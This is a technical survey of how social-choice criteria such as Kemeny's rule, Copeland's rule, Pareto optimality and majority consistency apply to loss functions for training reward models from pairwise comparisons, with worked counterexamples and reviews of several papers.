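Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even without features, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of candidates. Linear Kemeny includes this problem as a special case, because when each candidate's feature vector is a different standard unit vector, every ranking is feasible and the two rules coincide. A program can check all the feasible rankings when there are only a few features, but this is impractical with hundreds.

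In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) asked when minimising an easier replacement loss also minimises the weighted number of reversed comparisons, if scores can take any values. They showed that minimising this number is NP-hard by reduction from a classic problem, deleting as few arrows as possible from a graph so that no cycle remains. If a loss were easy to minimise and always led to the right answer, minimising it would give an easy way to solve the graph problem too, so most convex losses can't always lead to the right answer unless P = NP.

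One might hope that convex losses fail only on hard instances, such as those with many cycles. Duchi and colleagues proved that they also fail in a "low-noise" setting, where the best ranking is obvious. In this setting, whenever a has a net lead over b and b has one over c, the net lead of a over c is at least the sum of the other two. Numbers from one of their proofs give an example with 100 comparisons:

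- a beats b 25 times and never loses to it;
- a beats c 50 times and loses 24 times;
- b beats c once.

The net lead of a over c is 26, or 25 + 1, so the condition holds. The ranking a, b, c reverses 24 comparisons, the fewest possible. The Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of 0 to a, −0.79 to c and −3.26 to b, so it ranks c above b and reverses 25 comparisons.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the comparisons mean. If they are noisy measurements of a single quality, b's 25 straight losses to a are good evidence that b is worse than c, and one direct comparison should not override that evidence. If they record what people want, ranking b above c is reasonable, because the only person who compared the two preferred b. Duchi and colleagues measure success by the number of reversed comparisons, which fits the second interpretation.

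They found one convex loss that works exactly when ordering candidates by their net number of wins agrees with the majority on every pair. The loss produces this order by rewarding each winner's lead in proportion to the weight of the comparison and penalising large scores. In the example, the net wins are 51 for a, −24 for b and −27 for c, so the loss gives the right order. When all pairs have the same number of comparisons, the net-win order is the Borda order, so the loss still fails PMC on the earlier five-voter profile.

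The follow-up paper, *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012), extended the negative results and proposed combining people's partial preferences before fitting a model. The combined data can be a list or a set of relevance scores, and consistent convex losses exist for both. This avoids the hardness result by replacing the count of reversed pairs with other measures of ranking quality, such as those search engines use.

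### A smooth version of the count

A step function also gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the step with a sigmoid curve. Let Δ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Their Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

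σ(−Δ/τ).

The temperature τ > 0 sets how gradual the step is. The loss is close to 0 when the chosen response leads by many multiples of τ, 1/2 at a tie, and close to 1 when the chosen response trails by many multiples of τ. Unlike the logistic loss, it never exceeds 1.

As τ falls to zero, the average loss of any fixed θ without ties approaches the share of comparisons that θ reverses. An and colleagues also prove that if the best parameter vectors converge as τ falls, and the limit produces no ties, its ranking has the fewest disagreements among all rankings that the model can produce. With linear rewards, choosing this ranking is the linear Kemeny rule, so the limiting rule also fails PO.

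PMC doesn't require a low temperature if θ can be arbitrarily long. Suppose k of n voters prefer a to b, with k > n/2. For any rewards, the n voters' preferences on this pair contribute more than n − k to the loss, and they contribute at least n/2 if a's reward is no higher than b's. Lengthening a θ that produces the PMC ranking brings every pair's contribution arbitrarily close to its lower bound of n − k. Under any other ranking, some pair's contribution exceeds this bound by at least k − n/2, so that ranking can't be optimal.

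The sigmoid σ((r(b) − r(a))/τ) is also the probability that b ranks above a when independent Gumbel noise with scale τ is added to every reward and the candidates are ranked by the results. The total Soft Kemeny loss is therefore the average number of disagreements between the voters and this random ranking. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so if each candidate's reward can be set freely, smoothing never makes a poor ranking look better than the best one.

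This protection does not hold for linear rewards, because the random rankings may not be feasible. For example, a reward may have a single feature and be fitted to two comparisons, where the winner's feature minus the loser's is 10 in the first and −1 in the second. Every nonzero θ reverses one of the comparisons. With τ = 1, however, θ = 0.36 has a total loss of only about 0.62, because the first comparison adds almost no loss and the second is close to a tie.

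### Temperature and the length of θ

Soft Kemeny depends on θ and the temperature τ only through θ/τ, so lowering τ has the same effect on the loss as lengthening θ. The temperature matters only when something else fixes the scale of θ, such as a length limit, weight decay or the optimiser's step size.

Reward models usually have such limits on the length of θ, and at a high temperature τ these limits make the loss fail in the same way as convex losses. When all the reward gaps are much smaller than τ, the sigmoid is nearly linear, and a comparison influences θ in proportion to the length of its difference vector. In the six-candidate instance with p = 0.6, δ = 1/2 and ε = 1/10, the best θ of length at most R ranks c′ below c until R reaches about 8τ. With ε = 1/100, the threshold is about 13τ.

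The majority loss needed lengths of about 18 and 176 in the same two cases. Soft Kemeny needs smaller lengths partly because it keeps the vote counts. The unanimous preference for c′ over c has a net share of 1, while the other pairs have 0.2.

Mohri and Zhong's *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves a related result for classes of reward functions in which some pairs of responses always receive nearly equal scores. Linear rewards with a capped θ are an example if candidates can lie arbitrarily close together. On such a pair, every available reward has nearly the same loss whichever response it ranks first, so a loss close to the minimum guarantees nothing about the order. They aim the theorem at convex losses, but the proof requires only that the loss is continuous and never rises as the winner's lead grows, so it also applies to the sigmoid. They propose requiring a minimum lead and reducing it for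 responses with similar meanings.

### Where gradient descent gets stuck

A low temperature has its own cost. The gradient of Soft Kemeny with respect to the chosen response's lead is

−(1/τ) · σ(−Δ/τ) · (1 − σ(−Δ/τ)).

The gradient is largest at a tie, where its size is 1/(4τ), and it shrinks towards zero on both sides. An and colleagues emphasise that confidently correct pairs stop influencing the model, but the same happens to confidently wrong pairs. If the chosen response trails by 10τ, the gradient is about 5,500 times smaller than at a tie. The logistic loss, by contrast, has its largest gradients on these pairs. Training can therefore leave badly misranked pairs as they are, and a lower temperature makes this happen to more pairs.

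The loss can also have local minima. Consider one feature and four comparisons, with winner-minus-loser values of 10, −1, −1 and −1. A negative θ reverses only the first comparison, so linear Kemeny chooses it. With τ = 1, the loss is

σ(−10θ) + 3σ(θ),

which approaches its lowest value of 1 as θ becomes very negative. At θ = 0 the long comparison pulls with a strength of 10 and the three short ones together with a strength of 3, so gradient descent moves in the positive direction. With small steps, it comes to rest at θ ≈ 0.24, with a loss of about 1.76 and three of the four comparisons reversed.

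The logistic loss leads to the same mistake, with its minimum at a positive θ. The two losses share this problem because their gradients at θ = 0 always point in the same direction. Gradient descent from zero therefore starts by following the long difference vectors with either loss. The axioms hold for the global minimum of Soft Kemeny, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach it.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

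In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) had already used this sigmoid loss to rank game players and AI systems from their results. They treat each game or task as a vote and give every competitor its own rating within a fixed interval. They also cite a statistical argument for counting disagreements. If each vote is a noisy copy of one true ranking, as in a model that goes back to Condorcet, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be correct.

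Their main theorem concerns Condorcet winners. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two terms for a pair combine into one, and the loss becomes

K + Σ M(a, b) · σ((r(b) − r(a))/τ),

where the sum has one term for each unordered pair, M(a, b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a, and K does not depend on the ratings. If c is a Condorcet winner, M(c, b) is positive for every rival b, so raising c's rating while leaving the others unchanged always lowers the loss. At a global minimum, c therefore has the highest rating that the interval allows.

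Other competitors may share that rating, as Lanctot and colleagues note. Suppose six voters rank c, b, d and five rank b, c, d. If τ = 1 and the ratings must lie between 0 and 1, the optimum gives both c and b a rating of 1. Lowering b would reduce the loss from the six-to-five vote for c over b, but it would add more loss from the comparison with d, because all eleven voters rank b above d. The tie disappears once the interval is longer than about 3.7τ. Lanctot and colleagues used an interval from 0 to 100 by default and temperatures τ between 0.5 and 2, so their interval was much longer than needed to avoid this tie.

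The theorem doesn't carry over to linear rewards. Its proof relies on raising one candidate's rating without changing the others, which is usually impossible when all the ratings depend on a shared θ. The theorem's ratings, like other free rewards, don't extend to new candidates. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology*, a 2025 work that reviews the method for ordering vectors, notes that the problem must be solved again for a different set of items.

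Lanctot and colleagues tried three ways of computing the ratings. Ordinary gradient descent has no guarantee. A branch-and-bound method for sums of sigmoids finds a near-optimal solution, but it needs about m² variables, can take exponential time, and in practice became numerically unstable with five or more candidates. The third method uses a convex Fenchel–Young loss, which compares each vote with a ranking of randomly perturbed ratings. Gradient descent can minimise this loss reliably, but the loss lacks the Condorcet guarantee. On the five-voter profile where unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards violated PMC, the convex loss produces the same error, while the sigmoid loss ranks the Condorcet winner first.

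On that profile, raising the temperature also slows gradient descent. With a step size of 0.01, full gradient descent needed 289 iterations to reach the optimal ranking at τ = 0.5, 1,158 at τ = 1 and 4,661 at τ = 2. Each doubling of the temperature roughly quadruples the number of iterations because each step changes the ratio of ratings to temperature by an amount proportional to 1/τ².

### How well the ratings performed

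Lanctot and colleagues ran gradient descent on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib:

| Candidates | Profiles | Condorcet winner ranked first, when one exists | Average share of pairs ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 423 | 100% | 0 to 2.4% |
| 6 to 10 | 442 | 94–99% | 2.3–4.3% |
| 11 to 500 | 11,282 | 92–99% | Not computed |
| More than 500 | 533 | 56% | Not computed |

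The ranges cover the groups into which the profiles were divided. The largest average distance, 4.3 per cent, was for six candidates and amounts to about two thirds of one pair, so local minima caused little error in small profiles. In the last group, the average profile had about 2,190 candidates and 50 votes, and the method missed almost half of the Condorcet winners. Preference datasets for language models are closer to this group in size, though the models also share parameters between candidates.

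In simulated tournaments with twenty players and four players per game, both the sigmoid and the Fenchel–Young ratings came closest to the true ranking when at least 59 per cent of the pairs had never met. The hardest test used 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players. The researchers fitted ratings to 28,049 games and counted how many of the 21 pairs in each remaining game the ratings ordered wrongly:

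| Method | Pairs ordered wrongly per game |
|---|---|
| Fenchel–Young loss | 8.05 |
| Sigmoid loss | 8.10 |
| Elo, a Bradley–Terry rating | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Plurality | 8.57 |

Random guessing would get 10.5 pairs wrong. The sigmoid loss beat Elo by about a quarter of a pair, and the convex Fenchel–Young loss did slightly better still. The figures for both losses are their lowest test errors before the errors rose again, so they slightly overstate how well the losses performed. The results support counting disagreements as a practical method for sparse data, but they don't show that giving up convexity improves predictions. Lanctot and colleagues leave training language models to future work.

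### Soft Copeland does not implement Copeland's rule

An and colleagues propose a second loss, which they present as a smooth form of Copeland's rule. For one comparison it is

−tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ².

The first term levels off for large leads in either direction, and β > 0 controls how abruptly. It levels off because Copeland's rule counts only whether a candidate wins each pair, so a larger lead should not matter once the win is clear. The second term keeps the best reward gap finite.

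They support the name with two theorems. The first shows that, for a single pair, the best gap favours the majority's choice. The logistic loss also has this property, as they note, but it produces the Borda order when it has to fit many pairs at once. The second theorem defines a candidate's soft Copeland score and shows that in the limit it equals wins minus losses. These are wins and losses under the fitted reward, so the score only restates the candidate's position in the model's own ranking, whereas Copeland's rule counts wins among the voters.

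The following argument, which is not in their paper or taken from any other published source, shows that the loss approaches Kemeny's rule instead. If a share w of the voters prefer a to b, and Δ is the lead of a over b, the expected loss on that pair is

−(2w − 1) · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ².

The loss levels off before it is averaged, so the vote margin 2w − 1 remains as a weight in front. As β grows and λ shrinks, the hyperbolic tangent approaches +1 or −1, depending on which candidate leads. Reversing a majority then adds a penalty proportional to its margin. These penalties sum to the Kemeny count, up to an additive constant and a scale factor.

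Five candidates are enough to separate the two rules:

- a beats b, c and d, each by 55 to 45;
- b, c and d each beat e by 55 to 45;
- b beats c, c beats d and d beats b, each by 55 to 45;
- e beats a by 90 to 10.

Consistent voters can produce these results. In one example, 45 per cent rank e first, a second, and b, c and d below them; 45 per cent rank b, c and d at the top, then e, then a; and 10 per cent rank a first and e last. Within each group, 65 per cent of voters are split equally among the orders bcd, cdb and dbc, and the other 35 per cent are split equally among the reverse orders.

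Copeland's rule picks a, which has three wins. Candidates b, c and d have two each, and e has one. Now add up the margins that a ranking reverses, 0.1 for each narrow result and 0.8 for the win of e over a:

| Ranking | Majorities reversed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best with a first, such as a, b, c, d, e | e over a; one in the cycle | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Best with e above a, such as e, a, b, c, d | Three narrow ones involving a or e; one in the cycle | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

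No ranking with e above a does better than 0.4. For each of b, c and d, such a ranking must reverse either a's win over that candidate or that candidate's win over e, and it must also break the cycle. The limit of Soft Copeland therefore never ranks a first on this profile.

Stronger regularisation doesn't help. When λ is large, the rewards stay close together, the hyperbolic tangent is nearly linear, and free rewards follow the Borda order, which puts e first and a last. For small β, the first term is β times the Soft Kemeny loss, apart from a constant, so the two proposed losses are closely related.

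A different saturating curve would not solve the problem either. If a loss depends only on the ranking and adds up over votes, a ranking that is best for each of two groups is also best for both combined. Copeland's rule violates this property, called separability. To get the Copeland order, a developer has to remove the margins before adding up the losses, as Copeland RLHF does. This requires several votes on each pair, whereas Soft Copeland was meant to work on one comparison at a time.

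None of this makes *a* the better choice. Nine in ten voters prefer *e* to *a*, and a developer might well want the rule's choice to reflect that.

### The synthetic experiments and the table of axioms

An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic data with five, seven or nine alternatives. They generated preferences with a clear order, a very sharp order, near-ties or a cycle, and drew random comparisons from them. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was less reliable near ties. In another experiment, each comparison came from one of several hidden groups with different utilities. Soft Kemeny always ranked the Condorcet winner first when there was one, while Bradley–Terry often did not.

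These results are consistent with the five-candidate example. The Copeland and Kemeny rules both rank a Condorcet winner first when one exists, so a loss that picks the Copeland winner in such a profile could be following either rule. The two rules can pick different winners only when there is no Condorcet winner.

The experiments also gave every alternative its own free reward, so they avoid the situation in which linear Kemeny fails PO and don't test whether the losses can train a reward model with shared parameters. An and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns ideal minimisers and that they have not yet tried large annotation datasets.

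Their summary table of axioms can mislead a developer who uses linear rewards. It lists linear Kemeny as satisfying PO, but Ge and colleagues proved that it does not, using the twenty candidates above. It also lists the Bradley–Terry fit and all majority-only rules as satisfying PO, which contradicts two more of Ge and colleagues' theorems. Most of these entries would be right for Bradley–Terry and Kemeny with free rewards. But the table marks linear Kemeny as failing majority consistency, which is true only with restricted rewards, so the linear Kemeny row matches neither setting. The table also uses the label PMC for the requirement that a Condorcet winner come first, which no rule confined to linear rewards can always meet.

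## Restoring Pareto optimality by choosing the comparisons

All the rules so far change how a developer fits a reward to a given set of comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary convex loss and the linear reward but change the comparisons. They prove that Pareto optimality holds if the comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length. No real dataset meets these conditions, but a developer can measure how far a dataset departs from them and partly correct for it.

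### Comparisons as directions

A linear voter with vector v prefers a to b exactly when ⟨v, x_a − x_b⟩ > 0. This preference depends only on the difference vector z = x_a − x_b, so two pairs of responses with the same difference are the same comparison for linear voters. The direction of z determines which voters prefer a. Its length doesn't affect their preferences, but it does affect the loss, because the reward gap ⟨θ, z⟩ scales with it.

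A voter who prefers two directions z and z′ also prefers z + z′. A few labels therefore determine a voter's preference on a range of directions, including many that no annotator has seen. This lets Hollender and Kraiczy extend PO beyond the candidates in the profile. A vector θ satisfies PO over all directions if ⟨θ, z⟩ > 0 for every z with ⟨v_i, z⟩ > 0 for all voters i. This stronger version suits reward models, which are mainly used to score responses outside the training data.

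### The cone of voter vectors

This definition imposes infinitely many conditions on θ, but they reduce to one. The cone spanned by the voters' vectors is the set of all sums Σ λ_i v_i with weights λ_i ≥ 0. If the voters agree on at least one direction, θ satisfies PO over all directions exactly when it is a nonzero member of this cone. If they agree on none, every θ satisfies PO. Hollender and Kraiczy use the cone in their proofs but don't state this equivalence, so a derivation follows.

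If θ = Σ λ_i v_i and some weight is positive, then ⟨θ, z⟩ = Σ λ_i ⟨v_i, z⟩, which is positive whenever every voter prefers z. Conversely, if θ lies outside the cone, Farkas's lemma gives a direction z with ⟨v_i, z⟩ ≥ 0 for every voter and ⟨θ, z⟩ < 0. Adding to z a small multiple of a direction that all voters strictly prefer makes the voters' inequalities strict and keeps ⟨θ, z⟩ negative, so θ violates PO.

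In the six-candidate instance with δ = 1/2, the voters' vectors are (1, 4) and (−1, 0). Their cone consists of the vectors whose second coordinate is nonnegative and at least four times the first. The Bradley–Terry fit is close to (0.27, 0), which is outside the cone.

The equivalence also yields a rule that Hollender and Kraiczy don't propose, which is to estimate each voter's vector and average the vectors with positive weights. The average lies in the cone, so it satisfies PO over all directions. Ge and colleagues already suggested fitting a separate vector to each voter's comparisons, but their purpose was to fill in missing rankings.

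The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and each estimate is within distance e of the true vector. Then for any direction z of length 1, an estimated reward gap differs from the true one by at most e. The average is therefore right on every direction that all voters prefer by more than e, but it may be wrong when any voter's margin is smaller. The developer can infer the direction of a voter's vector from their choices, but not its length, and so must also set the lengths by convention, which affects the compromise.

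Estimation is easiest when the voters are a few written principles, because a language model can cheaply label the same pairs under each one. Human annotators usually label too few pairs to determine hundreds of coordinates. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 directions from a large pool of comparisons, so they had to estimate only each user's weights on those directions. With five comparisons per simulated user, a small model's accuracy on a benchmark of personal preferences rose from 71 to 90 per cent, but results became unstable with three. They measured how well the method predicts each user and did not test Pareto optimality.

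### The theorem on uniform comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a developer can obtain PO without estimating anyone's vector. Their total loss is

L(θ) = Σ ∫ ℓ(−⟨θ, z⟩) dz,

where the sum runs over voters and each integral covers the vectors z of length 1 that the voter prefers. The theorem assumes that:

- all voters and the reward are linear in the same fixed features;
- every voter judges comparisons spread uniformly over all directions;
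- every difference vector has the same length;
- ℓ is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with ℓ′(0) > 0, as the logistic loss is;
- at least two voters have different directions.

Every θ that minimises L then satisfies PO over all directions. The last assumption ensures that a minimum exists, because with a single voter direction the logistic loss keeps falling as θ grows. Lengths may also vary at random, provided they follow the same bounded distribution for every direction and every voter.

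The proof starts with one voter and a θ of fixed length. Because the comparisons are uniform, the voter's loss depends only on the angle between θ and v. In the plane, the voter prefers a half-circle of directions centred on v. As v turns away from θ, the half-circle loses directions at one end and gains their opposites at the other. θ ranked each lost direction correctly and ranks its opposite wrongly by the same gap, so the loss rises. The same argument works in higher dimensions, so turning θ towards a voter's v without changing its length always lowers that voter's loss.

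Now take a nonzero θ that violates PO. Some direction z has ⟨v_i, z⟩ > 0 for every voter, but ⟨θ, z⟩ < 0. (If ⟨θ, z⟩ is zero, a slightly different z makes it negative.) Scale both vectors to length 1 and consider

θ′ = (1 + t)θ + Mtz,

with t > 0. If M is large enough, ⟨θ′, v_i⟩ exceeds ⟨θ, v_i⟩ for every voter. A large M also makes θ′ shorter than θ for small t, since z points partly against θ, while for large t it is longer. At some t in between, the lengths are equal. The vector θ′ is then closer in angle to every voter than θ was, so every voter's loss is lower and θ was not optimal.

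For example, with voters (1, 0) and (0, 1), θ = (0.8, −0.6) lies outside the cone, and turning it to (0.9, 0.44) brings it closer to both voters. The proof separately rules out θ = 0, because a short step from zero in a direction that all voters prefer reduces the total loss.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, the exact direction of the optimum can also be derived. The term ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the winner's lead, equals −s/2 plus an even function of s. Under uniform comparisons, the even part depends only on the length of θ, and the −s/2 part sums to a negative multiple of ⟨θ, Σu_i⟩, where u_i is voter i's vector scaled to length 1. Among vectors of any given length, the loss is therefore lowest in the direction of Σu_i. Ordinary training on uniform comparisons thus carries out the averaging rule, even with anonymous labels.

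### Why equal lengths matter

Hollender and Kraiczy presented a version of their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, and claimed in its abstract that uniform coverage of the embedding space recovers the axiomatic guarantees. Their later revision narrows this claim by adding the condition on lengths, and includes a counterexample showing that the guarantees can fail without it. They completed the counterexample's proof with help from the language model GPT-6.

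In the counterexample, the directions of the comparisons are uniform in the plane, but the length of each comparison is the distance from the centre of an ellipse to its edge in that direction. Two groups of voters, nearly equal in size, point in nearly opposite directions. The published proof uses an ellipse that is almost a circle, but a more elongated one shows the effect more clearly. In the version used here, vertical comparisons are twice as long as horizontal ones, and 60 per cent of the voters point to 45° and 40 per cent to 224°, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal.

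The cone runs anticlockwise from 45° to 224°. With equal lengths, the Bradley–Terry fit points to 47°, inside the cone, but with the ellipse it points to about 40°, outside the cone, even though the labels are the same. All voters prefer the directions between 134° and 135°, but a vector at 40° ranks only directions up to 130° as improvements, so it reverses every unanimous preference.

The fit tilts towards the horizontal because almost every comparison has the same 60 to 40 split, so the logistic loss for each is lowest at the same reward gap. When the vertical difference is long, a smaller vertical coefficient is enough to produce that gap.

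### Why majorities still lose

PMC can likewise be extended to all directions. The extended axiom requires a rule to return a vector θ with ⟨θ, z⟩ > 0 for every direction z that a strict majority of voters prefers, whenever such a vector exists. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, with uniform comparisons of equal length, no strictly convex loss that meets the theorem's conditions guarantees this.

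Their proof places a share p of the voters at (0, 1) and the rest at (1, 0). When p is just below one half, (1, 0) is the only direction that PMC allows. At exactly one half, symmetry puts the optimum on the diagonal between the groups. The optimum moves continuously with p, so just below one half it is still close to the diagonal and far from (1, 0).

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. PMC requires θ to jump by 90° when a few voters change sides, and in many applications a developer might prefer a gradual compromise. They cite Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), who argue in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* that a criterion with a weight of 51 per cent should have 51 per cent of the influence. In their example, a hotel website user gives price a weight of 60 per cent, reviews 30 and location 10, and the Kemeny rule sorts by price alone. Lederer, Peters and Wąs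 recommend minimising the sum of squared disagreements with the input rankings instead. With two rankings, this squared rule divides the disputed pairs in proportion to the weights. In one example, price and review rankings of six hotels disagree on ten pairs, and when price has a weight of 70 per cent, the rule follows the price ranking on seven of them.

Bradley–Terry training on uniform comparisons behaves similarly when the two groups are at right angles. The table gives the percentage of disputed comparisons that each method decides in favour of the larger group.

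| Share of the larger group | Bradley–Terry, uniform comparisons | Squared Kemeny, before rounding | PMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 51% | 100% |
| 70% | 74% | 70% | 100% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% | 100% |

The compromise disappears when the groups' unit vectors point in exactly opposite directions. They then partly cancel, their sum points in the larger group's direction, and the ranking flips at 50 per cent, as it does under PMC.

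There are also serious arguments for majority rule, which Lederer and colleagues themselves call desirable in "epistemic and electoral settings". If voters are noisy observers of one correct ranking, the statistical case for the Kemeny rule applies, and blending in the minority's ranking adds error. If they are citizens with equal standing, deciding a disputed comparison in the minority's favour displeases more people than it pleases. No rule can avoid jumps altogether, either. When only one pair is in dispute, a rule that treats all voters and both responses alike, and never lowers a response's rank because it gained votes, has to switch the pair's order at 50 per cent.

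The objection to PMC is strongest when the voters are principles. If helpfulness has 51 per cent of the weight and harmlessness 49, harmlessness has no effect under PMC wherever the two conflict, which few developers would want. When the voters are people, the choice is more open, and a developer can compromise. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes a method with an adjustable balance between representing groups in proportion to their size and selecting the Condorcet winner.

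### From the theorem to a dataset

The easiest condition to meet is equal length, which the developer achieves by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. This changes no linear voter's preference. On the six-candidate instance with p = 0.6, δ = 1/2 and a very small ε, it moves the Bradley–Terry fit from about (0.27, 0) to about (0.03, 0.91). The new fit ranks c′ above c, as every voter does.

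The Pareto violation can return if some comparisons appear more often than others. For example, if the dataset contains each of the twelve comparisons between distant candidates ten times and each of the others once, the normalised fit is about (0.33, 0.28), and c′ again ranks below c.

Normalising also changes what the rewards mean. If two pairs have the same split of votes but one is ten times as far apart, that pair tends to receive a reward gap ten times as large, so the gap no longer translates directly into a probability of being chosen. The next stage of training depends on the size of reward gaps and may therefore need separate calibration.

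Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, found evidence that distance matters in real reward models. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the Bradley–Terry update still grew with the distance between the two responses' embeddings. Pairs that test reasoning, where a correct answer and a flawed one can look almost identical, had the smallest distances and produced the weakest updates. Dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in four settings, and accuracy on reasoning by 3 to 8 points.

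But Xie and colleagues multiply the loss by a weight, while the normalisation in Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem rescales the difference vector inside the loss. In the ellipse example, Xie and colleagues' weight would move the fit from about 40° to about 37°, further from the cone. Normalising each response's embedding separately doesn't help either, because the differences between embeddings still vary in length. Xie and colleagues tried one such method, layer normalisation, and average accuracy stayed the same. They did not test PO or PMC.

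Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking the directions with principal component analysis of the normalised differences. If directions were uniform in 768 dimensions, each component would account for 1/768 of the total, or about 0.13 per cent. Components far above that level indicate directions that the data over-represents. The analysis should leave the differences uncentred so that the result doesn't depend on which response in a pair comes first. Luo and colleagues ran principal component analysis on differences from 550,000 pairs in 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, which shows that the computation is practical at scale, although they were looking for kinds of preference, not imbalance.

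But equal components are not enough for Pareto optimality (PO). Suppose a dataset in the plane contains only the comparisons (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often. The lengths are equal and so are the two components. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the voters have the vector (3, −1) and 40 per cent have (−1, 3). The Bradley–Terry fit is then about (0.41, −0.41). All voters prefer the direction (1, 2), which gives them reward gaps of 1 and 5, but the fit gives it a gap of about −0.41. No comparison in the dataset is unanimous, so checking the ordinary version of PO would not reveal the problem.

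A developer who finds an imbalance can either give rare directions more weight or collect more comparisons. Reweighting can't help with directions that are missing from the data. Collecting comparisons that correct the imbalance is difficult because a developer chooses responses, not difference vectors, and nobody has shown that real responses can produce differences in every direction of a language model's embedding space.

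Hollender and Kraiczy give no bound for finite samples and name one as the natural next step. It would have to use an approximate version of PO. With two principles and 768 features, the cone is a wedge inside a plane. Random sampling will almost certainly push θ slightly out of that plane and so out of the cone, and every vector outside the cone reverses some unanimous preference. These reversals may occur only in directions that at least one voter barely prefers, so a useful bound would cover only preferences above some margin.

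### Whether common comparisons should count for more

Uniform coverage gives a direction that users meet every day the same weight as one that almost never occurs. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether a guarantee should do this, and whether an embedding space has any natural measure against which to balance the data. Uniformity depends on the units of the features, since doubling one feature skews a uniform set of directions. Rescaling the features transforms θ and the cone together, so it does not affect PO over all directions. However, it can change which point training selects inside the cone, so an arbitrary choice of units can shift the compromise between voters.

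A developer could reasonably give common comparisons more weight when settling disagreements, since errors on them affect more users. That argument is weaker for unanimous preferences, because a direction that was rare in the comparison data can become common after training on the reward changes the language model's responses.

Sampling can also favour majorities. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study Identity Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a uniform starting policy, the method ranks responses by their average win rate against responses drawn from the sampling distribution. They prove that no fixed distribution always puts a Condorcet winner first, but for each set of preferences with such a winner, some distribution does.

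The earlier five-voter profile, in which three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, shows how the choice of comparisons can change the ranking. Under uniform sampling, b has an average win rate of 63 per cent and a has 57 per cent, counting a response against itself as one half. If a makes up 80 per cent of the samples and b and c 10 per cent each, the rates are 52 per cent for a, 47 per cent for b and 37 per cent for c, which matches the majority's order. The developer has to know something about the preferences in advance to choose such a distribution. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some consistent majority orders, different distributions can put the best response in any position except last.

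## Neural reward models and learned features

Most of the guarantees so far assume that training adjusts a single parameter vector and leaves the features fixed. Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too. The Pareto failure comes from restricting the reward, so a more flexible reward removes it, but only if the reward is flexible enough for the particular set of candidates.

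### Polynomial rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the voters' rewards linear in the features but let the learned reward be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree D. They prove that, with only two features and three voters, a strictly convex loss can still violate both PO and PMC if it is bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, as the logistic loss is.

The case D = 1 shows how the proof works. Two voters have the vector (1, 0) and the third has (0, 1). Candidate a is at the origin, and a′ starts as a copy of it. If each candidate's reward could be set independently, the logistic loss would be lowest with rewards of 0 for a and a′, 0.52 for b and 0.88 for c. Hollender and Kraiczy place b and c so that the function −x − y produces these rewards, and then move a′ slightly, to (δ, δ).

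| Candidate | Position | Reward under (1, 0), two voters | Reward under (0, 1), one voter | Reward under −x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a′ | (δ, δ) | δ | δ | −2δ |
| b | (1.521, −2.041) | 1.521 | −2.041 | 0.52 |
| c | (1.876, −2.752) | 1.876 | −2.752 | 0.88 |

Each voter values one feature and is indifferent to the other, and all three prefer a′ to a. For small δ, however, the best linear fit stays close to −x − y, which penalises both features, and ranks a′ below a.

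For higher degrees, the proof needs more candidates so that no other polynomial fits equally well. Hollender and Kraiczy put D + 1 candidates on each of D parallel lines. If two polynomials of degree at most D agree on all of these candidates, their difference is zero at D + 1 points of each line, so it is zero along the whole line. The difference is therefore divisible by one linear factor for each line. These D factors have total degree D, so the difference is their product times a constant. Both polynomials are zero at the origin, which lies on none of the lines, so the constant is zero and the polynomials are identical. The construction uses D(D + 1) + 2 candidates, or 112 for degree 10.

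In the theorem, the degree is fixed before the candidates are chosen. A quadratic can give the four candidates above any rewards, so the fit behaves as it does with free rewards and puts a′ about 1.14 above a. PO then holds, but PMC still fails because a′ and b tie even though two of the three voters prefer b. The quadratic must also be very steep. With δ = 0.001, at least one coefficient must exceed 500, and weight decay strong enough to prevent this can bring back the Pareto violation.

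### Networks with one hidden layer

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for networks that sum k ReLU units, which are terms of the form max(0, linear function). For every width k ≥ 2, minimising the loss under some finite limit on parameter size violates PO on some profile.

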